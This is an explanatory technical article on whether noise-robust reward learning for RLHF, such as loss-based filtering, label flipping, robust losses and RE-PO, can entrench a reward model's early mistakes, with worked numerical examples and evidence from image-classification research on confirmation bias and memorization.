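# Can noise-robust reward learning entrench a model's early mistakes?

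## How reward models learn from noisy judgements

Some of what people want from an AI system, such as a helpful answer or a simulated robot's backflip, is easy to recognise but hard to write down as a formula. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a system when this happens. People judge examples of the system's behaviour, and a *reward model*, usually a neural network, learns from those judgements to score outputs. Further training then makes the system, known as the *policy*, more likely to produce outputs that score well. Errors in the reward model therefore tend to become errors in the policy.

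Some of the judgements are wrong, and many training methods try to limit the damage. A good number of them use the half-trained reward model to decide which judgements to trust. This is sensible if the model is mostly right by then, but risky otherwise.

### From comparisons to scores

The judgements usually come as *preference pairs*, each made up of two responses to the same prompt, or two clips of behaviour, and a label for the one a person or judge preferred. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used such pairs to train agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. They found that in some domains people could compare two short clips more easily than they could score one.

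A comparison contains no score, so the learner needs a rule linking the two. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. Write r(A) for the score that the reward model gives to response A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of about 2.2 points gives 0.9. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

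Training adjusts the network to make the recorded labels more probable. For each pair, the cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled winner. If the label favours A and the model gives A a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.105. If the model gives A only 0.1, the loss is 2.303. Training updates the network using the slope of this loss. With respect to the score gap, the slope has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of the labelled winner, so a pair at 0.1 pushes the scores nine times as hard as a pair at 0.9.

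*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that doesn't need a separate reward model. DPO defines a response's reward by how much more likely the response is under the policy than under a frozen reference model, measured on a logarithmic scale. Putting that reward into the Bradley-Terry loss lets preference pairs train the policy directly, so the policy also serves as the reward model.

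DPO uses the same kind of weighting. Rafailov and colleagues show that a DPO update is largest where the policy's implied ordering contradicts the label, and that the language model can degenerate without this weight. In both methods, labels that contradict the model have the most influence, which is desirable if the labels are right.

### Where wrong labels come from

*Label noise* means labels that differ from the judgement the learner should match, and the *noise rate* is their share of the data. Haste is one cause. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues spent three to five seconds on the average query. With long texts, labellers may also choose without checking the facts. Anthropic's HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") dataset contains crowdworkers' choices between chatbot replies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*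 (2022) reports that these workers, who weren't expected to check facts in any depth, often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work.

Other pairs have no clear winner. In one HH-RLHF example, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One reply asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program. For *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on the dataset, and their average scores for the two replies were almost identical. Sometimes the difficulty is a real trade-off. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes two summaries of a bride's anxious post about dress shopping. One misstated her worry, and the other was accurate but missed the point. Four labelers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one.

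Much of this disagreement is a matter of taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in one dataset, MultiPref, and 24% in another, HelpSteer2. Over 75% of the disagreements involved things like length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. Whether a dissenting vote counts as noise depends on what the reward model is supposed to match. If it is supposed to match the majority, every minority vote is noise, even where nobody made a mistake.

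People's own judgements also vary from one occasion to the next. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found an annotator who rated the same routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

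The judge is increasingly a language model, and its errors can consistently lean in one direction. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising clinicians and then rank all eight answers with the names hidden. To separate bias from quality, they compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the rank the other seven gave it. Every model favoured its own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Unlike an accidental misclick, this kind of error recurs across thousands of labels.

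### How much noise there is

Published figures measure different things. Several count how often people agree, including those in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT. Others try to count wrong labels directly. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran five public datasets through Cleanlab, software that flags labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions. Wang and colleagues counted the pairs where the average prediction of their ten reward models contradicted the label. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) had a more reliable standard because a programmed reward defines the right answer in its simulated robot tasks.

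| Comparison | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's training labelers with each other | 72.6% agree | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* |
| A separate group of labelers with each other | 77.3% agree | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* |
| Anthropic researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% agree | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* |
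| HH-RLHF labels against ten reward models | about 25% contradicted | Wang and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF labels against Cleanlab | 38.97% flagged | Pan and colleagues |
| SHP labels against Cleanlab | 47.77% flagged | Pan and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback labels (from GPT-4) against Cleanlab | 6.09% flagged | Pan and colleagues |
| HelpSteer labels against Cleanlab | 3.58% flagged | Pan and colleagues |
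| PKU-SafeRLHF labels against Cleanlab | 1.44% flagged | Pan and colleagues |
| Human labels on two simulated robot datasets against the programmed reward | 60% and 55% wrong | *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* |

If each pair has a right answer and two people each miss it independently with probability ε, they agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². An agreement rate of 73% then implies that each person errs on about 16% of pairs, not 27%. The 63% figure implies an error rate of roughly a quarter if researchers and crowdworkers err equally often, or 37% for the crowdworkers if the researchers are always right. These estimates are too low if people share a bias, because two people who make the same mistake count as agreeing.

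A more awkward weakness of the directly estimated rates is that Cleanlab and the ten-model vote both treat a label as suspect when a trained model contradicts it, which assumes that the model is the better judge. On HH-RLHF, their estimates are as far apart as 25% and 39%. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with only 16.4% of the original labels among the 500 validation pairs that the vote rated lowest. This gives the vote some outside support, but it also relies on a model's judgement. The robot figures don't rely on a trained model, and they are startling because labels that are wrong more than half the time are worse than coin tosses. However, the people may have been judging something other than what the programmed reward measures.

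### One noise rate for all, or a verdict on each label

One way of coping treats noise as a single number. Christiano and colleagues assumed a flat 10% chance that the person had answered at random, on the grounds that people slip at some constant rate however obvious the choice. Label smoothing, known in its DPO form as cDPO, trains on a blend that puts weight 1 − ε on the label as recorded and ε on its reverse. Robust DPO subtracts the reversed term instead. In the form that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives, where ε is the noise rate,

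robust loss = [(1 − ε) × loss on the recorded label − ε × loss on the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε)

If labels flip at random at rate ε, this loss equals, on average, the loss that clean labels would give. At ε = 0.5, the denominator is zero and the labels contain no information. All these methods apply one rate, fixed in advance, to every pair, and none of them uses the model to judge whether a particular label is correct.

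Real noise is unlikely to be so uniform. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (Li and Zhu, 2024) separates instance-independent noise, where the chance of a wrong label doesn't depend on the example's content, from instance-dependent noise, where it does. Pan and colleagues argue that noise in preference data is instance-dependent, because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Ideally, the learner would have a separate error rate for each label, but *CleanRM* (2026) points out that these rates generally can't be determined from noisy feedback alone. The missing information has to come from another source, and the easiest one to use is the model already in training.

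*Self-filtering* means using that model to decide which labels to drop, down-weight or reverse. The most common signal is the loss. Under the *small-loss rule*, labels that the model already fits well count as clean and the rest as suspect.

Dropping a label removes its pair from training. Pan and colleagues' method compares labels with the model's scores for similar texts and drops the pairs that match worst. The share it drops equals Cleanlab's estimate of the noise rate. With an estimate like the one for HH-RLHF, the method would drop nearly two in five pairs.

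Down-weighting keeps the pair but reduces its effect on training. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) describes a DPO-style method that makes smaller updates on pairs whose margin is brittle, meaning a small change to the model would erode it.

*Flipping* goes furthest because it reverses a label when the model confidently predicts the opposite, then trains on the reversed label. Wang and colleagues flipped the labels on the fifth of HH-RLHF pairs that their ten models rated lowest, and reward models trained on the flipped pairs did better on validation data. They combined the ten models' ratings between training runs instead of during one, but those models had still been trained on the same labels they were rating.

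### The label that would have helped

Suppose a reward model has learned to score long answers above short ones. A user asks for the boiling point of water at sea level. One response gives the correct figure in one line, and the other runs to four paragraphs and gets it wrong. A careful annotator prefers the short one, but the model gives that choice a probability of 0.1. The annotator's choice is a *corrective label*, which is a correct label that contradicts the model's current ordering.

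Whether a label is corrective depends on the model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They found that an older model rewarded verbose answers, while several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove that bias, penalised them. For those newer models, a corrective label would often favour the longer answer.

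The treatments described above affect the boiling-point label very differently. The figures below, calculated from the formulas with ε = 0.1, give each treatment's push on the gap between the two scores. Positive numbers favour the short answer.

| Treatment | Push |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 0.90 |
| Label smoothing | 0.80 |
| Robust DPO formula | 1.03 |
| Flat 10% chance of a random answer | 0.58 |
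| Down-weighting to one tenth | 0.09 |
| Dropping | 0 |
| Flipping | −0.10 |

Smoothing and the robust formula leave the correction mostly intact. The random-answer assumption is a borderline case because it uses one rate for everybody but still down-weights surprising labels somewhat. If the model gave the short answer a probability of 0.01, the label's push on the model would fall to 0.15, compared with 0.99 under the ordinary loss. Dropping the label loses the correction entirely, and flipping it trains the model further in its original mistake.

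Suppose instead that the annotator had clicked carelessly and the short answer was the bad one. If the model again gave it 0.1, every number in the table would be the same, but dropping or flipping the label would be an improvement. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) raise both possibilities. They treat low loss as an effective sign of a reliable pair, but warn that a model filtering by its own loss will inevitably introduce bias.

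One view is that a reward model that filters its own labels can entrench its early mistakes, because it filters out the labels that would correct them. This self-reinforcement of errors is known as confirmation bias. The opposing view is that the model usually won't entrench its mistakes, because networks tend to learn the patterns common to many correct labels before they memorize individual wrong ones, so even a partly trained model is useful for deciding which labels to trust.

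## The case that self-filtering locks mistakes in

Self-filtering can reinforce a reward model's early mistakes. Suppose that, early in training, the model ranks some kind of pair the wrong way round. The small-loss rule drops the correct labels on those pairs and keeps those that agree with the mistake. Training on the remaining labels makes the model more confident in the mistake, so at the next pass the correct labels look even more like noise.

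More data doesn't fix this, though it usually helps a badly trained model. A filter that drops 80 correct labels out of 100 will drop 800 out of 1,000. The problem is also hard to notice during training, because the loss on the surviving labels falls, the model agrees with nearly all of them, and the filter appears to have removed a lot of noise. Anyone who takes the share of dropped labels as the noise rate will blame the annotators for the model's mistakes.

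This kind of confirmation bias can arise whenever a model's own predictions determine which labels it trains on or what those labels are. Dropping and down-weighting change how much each human label counts, while flipping replaces some human labels with new ones.

### A hundred pairs and a cut-off

Suppose annotators label 100 preference pairs, each with a short correct answer and a long wrong one, and get 20 of the labels wrong. The model has learned to favour long answers, so in each pair it gives the correct answer a 0.05 probability of being better. Each correct label then has a loss of −ln 0.05 = 3.00, and each wrong label has a loss of −ln 0.95 = 0.05. A filter that drops every label with a loss above 1 removes all 80 correct labels and keeps all 20 wrong ones.

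Ordinary training would have fixed the mistake. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Each correct label pushes the score gap towards the right answer with strength 1 − q, and each wrong label pushes it the other way with strength q. With 80 correct labels, 20 wrong ones and q = 0.05, the net push towards the right answer is 80 × 0.95 − 20 × 0.05 = 75. The pushes balance when 80(1 − q) = 20q, or q = 0.8, so the model ends up with the right ranking and the wrong labels only lower its confidence. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this unfiltered case in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. They trained a reward model on repeated noisy labels for a single pair of responses, and the probability settled near one minus the noise rate.

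With the filter on, the only remaining push on q is 20 × 0.05 = 1, and it is in the wrong direction. None of the remaining labels push q back up, so it drifts to zero.

A small difference in where q starts can decide whether the filter improves the model or harms it. A loss of 1 corresponds to a probability of 1/e, or about 0.37, so the filter keeps the correct labels when q is above 0.37 and the wrong ones when q is below 0.63. If q starts below 0.37, only the wrong labels survive and the mistake becomes permanent. If q starts between 0.37 and 0.63, all 100 labels survive and the 80 correct ones outweigh the 20 wrong ones, so q climbs towards 0.8. Once q passes 0.63, the filter drops the wrong labels and the correct ones carry q towards 1, which is a better result than ordinary training gives.

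A more lenient cut-off lowers the tipping point, but if it is too lenient, the filter stops removing wrong labels. A filter that drops labels with a loss above 2 keeps the correct ones as long as q is above 0.14, but it also keeps the wrong ones until q reaches 0.86. A climbing model never gets that far because training on the full set of labels holds it at 0.8, so the filter is harmless only because it has no effect. In this example, a filter that removes any wrong labels as the model climbs must have a tipping point above the noise rate of 0.2.

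Some filters drop a fixed share of the data instead of using a cut-off. That would be safe on these 100 pairs alone, but not in a larger dataset. With only the 100 pairs, dropping the 20 labels with the highest loss would remove 20 correct ones and leave 60 correct against 20 wrong, so the model would recover. Suppose instead that the 100 pairs are mixed with 900 others, on which the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and 180 of the labels are wrong. Those wrong labels have a loss of 2.30, which is less than the 3.00 of the 80 corrective labels. A filter that drops the 200 labels with the highest loss would therefore remove all 80 corrective labels first, then 120 of the wrong ones. The noise rate would fall from 20% to 10% across the whole dataset, but rise from 20% to 100% on the original kind of pair.

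A filter can therefore improve the data on average and still entrench a mistake. An overall measure of label quality, or of accuracy on typical pairs, would show only the improvement.

The example leaves out the effect of training on other pairs. A real network scores all pairs with the same parameters, so this training may raise q above the threshold even while the filter is dropping the labels on the 100 pairs.

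### Robust losses that filter in all but name

A method can remove a correction without using a cut-off. Many noise-robust losses change how much each label influences the model, and some shrink that influence toward zero where the model is most confidently wrong.

As before, p is the probability that the model gives to the labelled winner, and ε is the assumed noise rate. The push is the rate at which the loss falls as the score gap moves in the label's favour. Since p is a sigmoid of that gap, p itself rises at the rate p(1 − p), and the rest follows from the chain rule:

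- Cross-entropy has the push already given, 1 − p.
- Under label smoothing, the reversed label pushes the other way with strength p, which leaves (1 − ε)(1 − p) − εp = 1 − p − ε.
- Robust DPO, or rDPO, subtracts the reversed term, which therefore pushes in the same direction as the recorded label.
- Mean absolute error is simply 1 − p, so its push is p(1 − p). Its loss on a label and its loss on the reverse always add up to 1. Flipping labels at random therefore rescales the average loss without changing which model minimises it.
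- A two-state loss assumes that each recorded label is either right, with probability 1 − ε, or reversed, with probability ε. The chance of seeing the recorded label is then (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), and the loss is minus the logarithm of that chance.

The table gives the results for ε = 0.2. Dropping and flipping apply to labels with a loss above 1.

| Treatment | Push towards the labelled winner | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.01 |
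|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 − p | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Label smoothing | 1 − p − ε | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| rDPO | [(1 − ε)(1 − p) + εp] / (1 − 2ε) | 0.43 | 0.83 | 1.32 |
| Mean absolute error | p(1 − p) | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Two-state loss | (1 − 2ε)p(1 − p) / [(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)] | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Dropping | 0 if dropped, otherwise 1 − p | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Flipping | −p if flipped, otherwise 1 − p | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

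At p = 0.01, mean absolute error and the two-state loss cut a label's effect on the model's update to between 1% and 3% of the ordinary amount, which is close to dropping the label. Neither has a step called filtering, so a practitioner could easily choose one without realising that it filters.

rDPO shows that robustness to noise doesn't require this. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, show that its push exceeds the ordinary one by ε / (1 − 2ε), whatever the value of p. The adjustment is the same whether the model accepts the label or confidently rejects it. In the 100-pair example, the total push under rDPO comes to 100(1 − q), exactly what 100 correct labels would give. There is no tipping point.

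The researchers tested rDPO by training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews after flipping 40% of the preference labels at random. After 1,000 steps, rDPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean labels. On the noisy labels, ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and label smoothing 0.83. The test suited rDPO because the noise was random and its rate was known.

However, wrong labels also push the model harder. The updates are correct only on average, so the model needs more data before the errors cancel. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues derive a bound under which the amount of data needed grows by a factor of roughly 1 / (1 − 2ε)², where ε is the noise rate. The factor is 2.8 at a noise rate of 20% and 25 at 40%. This need for more data helps explain why people keep turning to losses that fade when the model strongly disagrees with a label.

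The two-state loss has appeared more than once. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which gives the same formula with ε = 0.05, because half of all random answers are right. The loss that Wang, Liu and colleagues propose for reward models looks different but differs from the two-state loss only by a constant, so its gradient is identical. They argue that it is an advantage for the gradient to fade on badly misranked pairs because those pairs are often mislabelled, which is also the reasoning behind the small-loss rule. With ε = 0.2, a model trained with their loss learns most from labels at p = 1/3 and almost nothing from labels with p near zero.

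They also advise setting the noise parameter ε high enough to cover any noise the data might contain. Raising ε from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the push at p = 0.01 from 0.03 to 0.005, so choosing a high value as a precaution makes the filter stricter.

In their experiments, the fading improved the results. On a summarization dataset with 40% of the labels flipped, they had each reward model pick the best of 20 responses from a Llama model, and GPT-5 compared the pick with the Llama model's default response. The pick won 77.5% of the time with their loss, 69.1% with cross-entropy and 68.6% with the reward-model version of rDPO. Discounting surprising labels works best when the flips are random, as they were here, so the result doesn't show what happens when the surprising labels are right.

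### Locked in, or only delayed

A label whose push is fading isn't quite the same as a dropped label. The next table shows the total push from all 100 pairs in the worked example, starting from q = 0.05 and again with ε = 0.2.

| Treatment | Total push towards the right answer | Where q ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 75 | 0.80 |
| Label smoothing | 63 | 0.68 |
| rDPO | 95 | near 1 |
| Mean absolute error | 2.9 | near 1, slowly |
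| Two-state loss | 9.2 | near 1, slowly |
| Dropping | −1 | near 0 |
| Flipping | −5 | near 0 |

Mean absolute error and the two-state loss greatly reduce the weight of the 80 correct labels, but never to zero. The total push is always in the right direction, so neither loss has a tipping point in this example. They do make correction slower. If the score gap moves in proportion to the total push, climbing from q = 0.01 to q = 0.5 takes about 24 times as much training with mean absolute error as with cross-entropy, and about 7.5 times as much with the two-state loss. If training stops before q reaches 0.5, the mistake remains even though the method never discarded a label.

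The claim that robust losses lock mistakes in is too strong when the noise rate is fixed in advance and most labels on a given pair are right. It is more plausible when the method estimates the noise rate from the model's own predictions.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, do exactly that. Their method uses expectation-maximization, a standard procedure that alternates between guessing hidden facts and updating the model on those guesses. The hidden fact here is whether each label is correct. If η is the annotator's estimated reliability, the probability that a label is correct is

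w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)]

RE-PO then trains with weight w on the recorded label and 1 − w on its reverse. When the underlying loss is DPO's, the push is w − p, which equals the two-state push with ε = 1 − η. As long as η is above one half, w is larger than p, so the label's push shrinks but keeps its direction. Cao and colleagues write instead that for a noisy label, w approaches 0 and the loss reverses towards the true preference.

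In the next step, RE-PO creates the feedback by resetting η to the average of w over the annotator's labels. Suppose an annotator labelled only the 100 pairs in the example, and η starts at 0.9. With q = 0.05, each correct label gets w = 0.32 and each wrong one gets 0.99, so η falls to 0.46. An η below one half means the method in effect treats the annotator as usually wrong. w is then smaller than p, and every label pushes the model away from the response that the annotator chose.

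The model may recover before η falls far enough to lock the mistake in. In practice, RE-PO moves η only a tenth of the way towards the new average at each batch, and while η is still high, the 100 pairs push the model strongly towards the right answer. An annotator whose other labels mostly agree with the model would also keep a high η, so the mistake locks in only if the model rejects most of an annotator's labels. Cao and colleagues used one η for the whole dataset in their main experiments, and a mistake about one kind of pair would barely move it.

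The paper acknowledges that if the starting model is badly misaligned, the method could place high confidence in incorrect labels and fail to remove the noise. Its proof that η converges to the true reliability assumes a perfectly calibrated model, so it doesn't cover this case.

The RE-PO experiments did not show this failure. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where a language model compares answers with reference outputs, RE-PO raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% for a Mistral model and from 40.8% to 44.1% for a Llama model. In tests that added known amounts of artificial noise to copies of a dataset, the estimated reliability closely followed the true one. These results are good evidence that the method works when the starting model is decent. But both models in the main comparison had already been instruction-tuned, so they started far from the conditions in which self-filtering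 would lock mistakes in.

### What happened in image classifiers

The classic experiments on confirmation bias are several years old and come from image classification. The clearest concerns *pseudo-labels*, which are a network's own predictions used as labels for unlabelled images. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as birds, dogs and aeroplanes. They kept the labels of only 500 training images. The network trained on those images for ten passes and then on the full set, and at the end of each pass its latest predictions became the labels for the unlabelled images.

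This simple version got 52.44% of validation images wrong with 500 labelled images and 11.40% wrong with 4,000. A separate network trained on only the 500 labels, with extra safeguards against overfitting, had a test error of 43.64%. The 52.44% and 43.64% figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that training on its own labels may have done the first network more harm than good.

Arazo and colleagues also found that the network became much more certain of its wrong answers during training. A network that merely lacked information would probably have stayed unsure about the images it got wrong. They describe the result as a model that "will tend to resist new changes".

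Two remedies reduced the error. Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions, which discourages extreme confidence. With 500 labels, it cut the error from 52.44% to 32.10%. Guaranteeing that at least 16 of the 100 images in each training batch had real labels, rather than the one or so expected by chance, cut the error from the same starting point to 35.08%. Using both remedies cut it to 13.68%.

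Even with both remedies, a different network still had an error of 29.50%, which Arazo and colleagues attributed to the network fitting incorrect pseudo-labels while failing to learn the real ones. Adding a little dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced the error to 14.14%.

*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) likewise reports that confirmation bias gets worse as real labels become scarcer. It found that extra pseudo-labels helped more when added early in training, which fits the idea that early errors do the most damage.

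Pseudo-labelling is a harsher setting than most reward learning. With 500 real labels, the network supplied about 99% of its own training targets, and an unlabelled image has no human label to check a bad guess against. The closest equivalent in preference learning is flipping labels, but this usually replaces only a minority of them.

*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) is a better match, because every image starts with a label and some of the labels are wrong. It first trains the networks on all the data as a warm-up. It then fits two bell curves to the losses, one for low losses and one for high, and calculates the probability that each label belongs to the low-loss group. If that probability is below a threshold, usually 0.5, the method discards the label but keeps the image, and the networks predict a new label for it.

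Filtering copes very well with noisy labels. With 80% of CIFAR-10's labels randomised, DivideMix reached 93.2% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training. Li and colleagues nevertheless warn that a network trained on its own division of the data tends to confirm its mistakes. When a wrong label enters the clean group, the network fits it, so its loss stays low and it remains in the group. DivideMix therefore uses two networks, each of which divides the data for the other.

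They also found a case where warm-up training made the sorting fail. When they swapped 40% of the labels between similar classes, such as deer and horse, the network fitted the wrong labels so quickly during warm-up that almost every loss was close to zero, and the two bell curves could not separate clean labels from noisy ones. They spread the losses out again by penalising confident predictions during warm-up.

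The division also becomes outdated, because DivideMix sorts the labels only once per pass through the data and a sorting error stays in force until the next pass. In *SemiNLL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2020) instead sorted each small batch just before training on it. With 80% noise, accuracy rose from 89.30% to 91.91% on CIFAR-10 and from 43.25% to 58.07% on CIFAR-100, a harder version with 100 classes. With 20% noise, the change made almost no difference. The experiment altered little except the timing of the sorting, so it is fairly direct evidence that errors build up between sorts, at least when the labels are very noisy.

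In *Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021) examined DivideMix's errors. They randomised 90% of CIFAR-10's labels and, at each pass, compared the network's prediction for every training image with both the given label and the true one. The predictions rarely matched wrong labels, so the filter was working as intended. But for a large share of images throughout training, the prediction matched neither the given label nor the true one. DivideMix had replaced wrong labels with wrong guesses, which then became training targets.

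Their remedy, Robust LR, trains on a blend of the given label and the network's guess, weighted by the estimated probability that the label is clean. At 90% noise it reached 92.8%, against 76.0% for DivideMix. Much of that gain probably comes from distorting the training images more heavily rather than from reducing confirmation bias, because an earlier method with the same distortions had already reached 89.6%.

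In a narrower and more informative comparison, Chen and colleagues kept everything else in Robust LR but replaced the blend with an all-or-nothing choice between the given label and the model's guess. At noise rates up to 80%, this lowered peak accuracy by at most 0.2 points. At 90%, peak accuracy fell from 92.8% to 73.8%, and average accuracy over the last ten passes fell to 23.9%. Even at 90%, confirmation bias may not fully explain the drop, because the bell-curve fitting had also become unstable and in some rounds rated more than 95% of the labels as probably clean. Chen and colleagues say that further tuning can steady it.

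Learning is possible at a 90% noise rate only because there are ten classes. Random relabelling leaves 19% of the labels correct and gives each wrong class about 9%, so the correct class is still the most common label. A preference pair has only two options, so when more than half the labels are wrong, the wrong option is the more common label. The collapse at 90% therefore has no direct counterpart in preference data.

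## The case that the early model is a good judge of labels

The hundred-pair example started with a model that gave the wrong answer 95% probability on every pair. The opposing view is that ordinary training seldom produces such a model. A network can fit many correct labels at once by learning the rule behind them, such as a preference for accurate answers. A label from a careless click fits no rule, so the network has to learn it as an exception, which takes longer. For a while the network has learned the rule but not the exceptions, and a high loss during that time usually means the label is wrong.

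If this is right, the early model is a better judge of labels than the finished one, because a model eventually memorizes the errors under ordinary training. Small-loss methods therefore start filtering after the warm-up but before memorization sets in.

### Patterns first, exceptions later

The original experiments were in image classification. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after replacing 20% to 80% of the labels with random ones. The networks could eventually fit the random labels, but their accuracy on clean validation images peaked before they had fitted most of the training set, then fell as they fitted the noise.

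Arpit and colleagues also measured how often a tiny change to an image would change the predicted class. It did so much more often once the networks were fitting noise, which suggests that the noise required a more complicated rule. In another experiment, they trained 100 networks from different random starts for a single pass through the data. With real data, the networks tended to get the same images right and wrong. With random data, the images differed much less in difficulty. The researchers concluded that training exploits "patterns shared by multiple training examples".

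The single-pass experiment gives less support for filtering very early. Some correctly labelled images were consistently misclassified after one pass, so a small-loss filter would have treated their labels as suspect. Designers can, however, lengthen the period in which filtering is useful. Of the safeguards that Arpit and colleagues tried, dropout was best at slowing the memorization of random labels without reducing accuracy on real data.

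Language models can behave the same way. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes models that learned addition from a training set with some wrong sums. By step 4,000, the models gave the correct answer to nearly 100% of the wrongly labelled problems, although they had never seen those answers. They memorized the wrong answers only afterwards.

Reward models usually start from a pretrained language model, which may make the early model a better judge of labels. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) found that BERT, an early pretrained language model, resisted label noise for a long phase of fine-tuning, as did the related models RoBERTa and DeBERTa. By contrast, a pretrained image network began memorizing wrong labels immediately. The paper attributes BERT's resistance mostly to its pretraining, which had prepared it to learn general patterns.

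### Why correct labels win first

In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) flipped 40% of CIFAR-10's labels at random and trained a standard image network on the result. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images. Later it switched to predicting the wrong labels.

They then proved that the same thing happens in a far simpler model, a linear classifier that separates two clusters of points. The clusters' centres lie in opposite directions, and each point is its cluster's centre plus random variation. The classifier starts undecided, so at first every label pushes it equally hard. With 1,000 labels and a noise rate of 20%, 800 labels push it towards the true dividing line and 200 push it away. By contrast, only a point's own label consistently pushes the classifier to fit that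 point's random variation.

The first training step shows the competition. Let ε be the noise rate, n the number of points, d the number of dimensions and σ the size of the random variation in each dimension. If the distance from each centre to the midpoint is 1, the score of a mislabelled point moves towards its true class in proportion to

(1 − 2ε) − σ²d/n

on average. The first term is the combined effect of all the labels on the common pattern, and the second is the effect of the point's own wrong label. At a noise rate of 20% the first term is 0.6, so the classifier moves towards the right answer even on a mislabelled point if σ²d/n is below 0.6. At 45% noise the first term is only 0.1, and the pattern wins only if the points vary much less.

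Memorization follows because the correct labels push less on the classifier once it fits them. Suppose the classifier now gives the true class a probability of 0.95 everywhere. The 800 correct labels push with a total strength of 800 × 0.05 = 40, and the 200 wrong ones with 200 × 0.95 = 190. In the hundred-pair example, this imbalance only held the model's confidence down to 0.8, because the model treated all the pairs alike. A model with enough dimensions can instead use what is peculiar to each point to fit its wrong label, with little effect on most other points. Liu and colleagues prove that their classifier eventually memorizes every wrong label.

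The proof assumes that label errors are scattered. If the wrong labels followed a rule of their own, they would also push the classifier in a consistent direction, and it could learn that rule early too. The proof also assumes that the classifier starts with no preference between labels, which isn't true of a reward model with an early mistake.

Liu and colleagues built a method on this result, early-learning regularization (ELR). It keeps a running average of the model's past predictions for each example and adds a term to the loss that rewards agreement with that average. For a preference pair, once the average has caught up with the current prediction, the push towards the labelled winner is

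1 − p + λ(p − 1/2)

where λ sets the strength of the extra term. With λ = 3, a label that the model gives a probability of 0.9 pushes with strength 1.30 instead of 0.10, so correct labels keep their influence after the model has learned them. A label at 0.01 has a push of −0.48, which means that it moves the model in the opposite direction, as flipping would.

This worked well on random noise. ELR raised accuracy from 81.9% to 89.2% with 40% of CIFAR-10's labels randomised, and from 53.8% to 73.9% with 80% randomised. But the method strengthens whatever the model predicted early on. In the hundred-pair example with λ = 3, the formula gives a tipping point at q = 0.35, below which the model's confidence in its mistake keeps growing.

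### When the wrong labels come first

Most of this evidence comes from experiments with random errors, which are the easiest kind to tell apart from a pattern. *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2019) noted that researchers had not verified such findings in controlled experiments with real errors. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) collected new labels for the CIFAR training images from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and found that the workers' errors caused problems that artificial noise did not.

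*NoiseBench* (2024) tested when models start to memorize wrong labels. It trained them for 100 passes on named-entity recognition, which means marking the names of people, places and organisations in text. The labels contained either real errors, including those of experts and crowd workers, or simulated ones. Models memorized the simulated errors late in training. They began memorizing the real errors immediately, with no separate early phase in which they learned only the general pattern, so a warm-up could not have been timed to end before memorization began.

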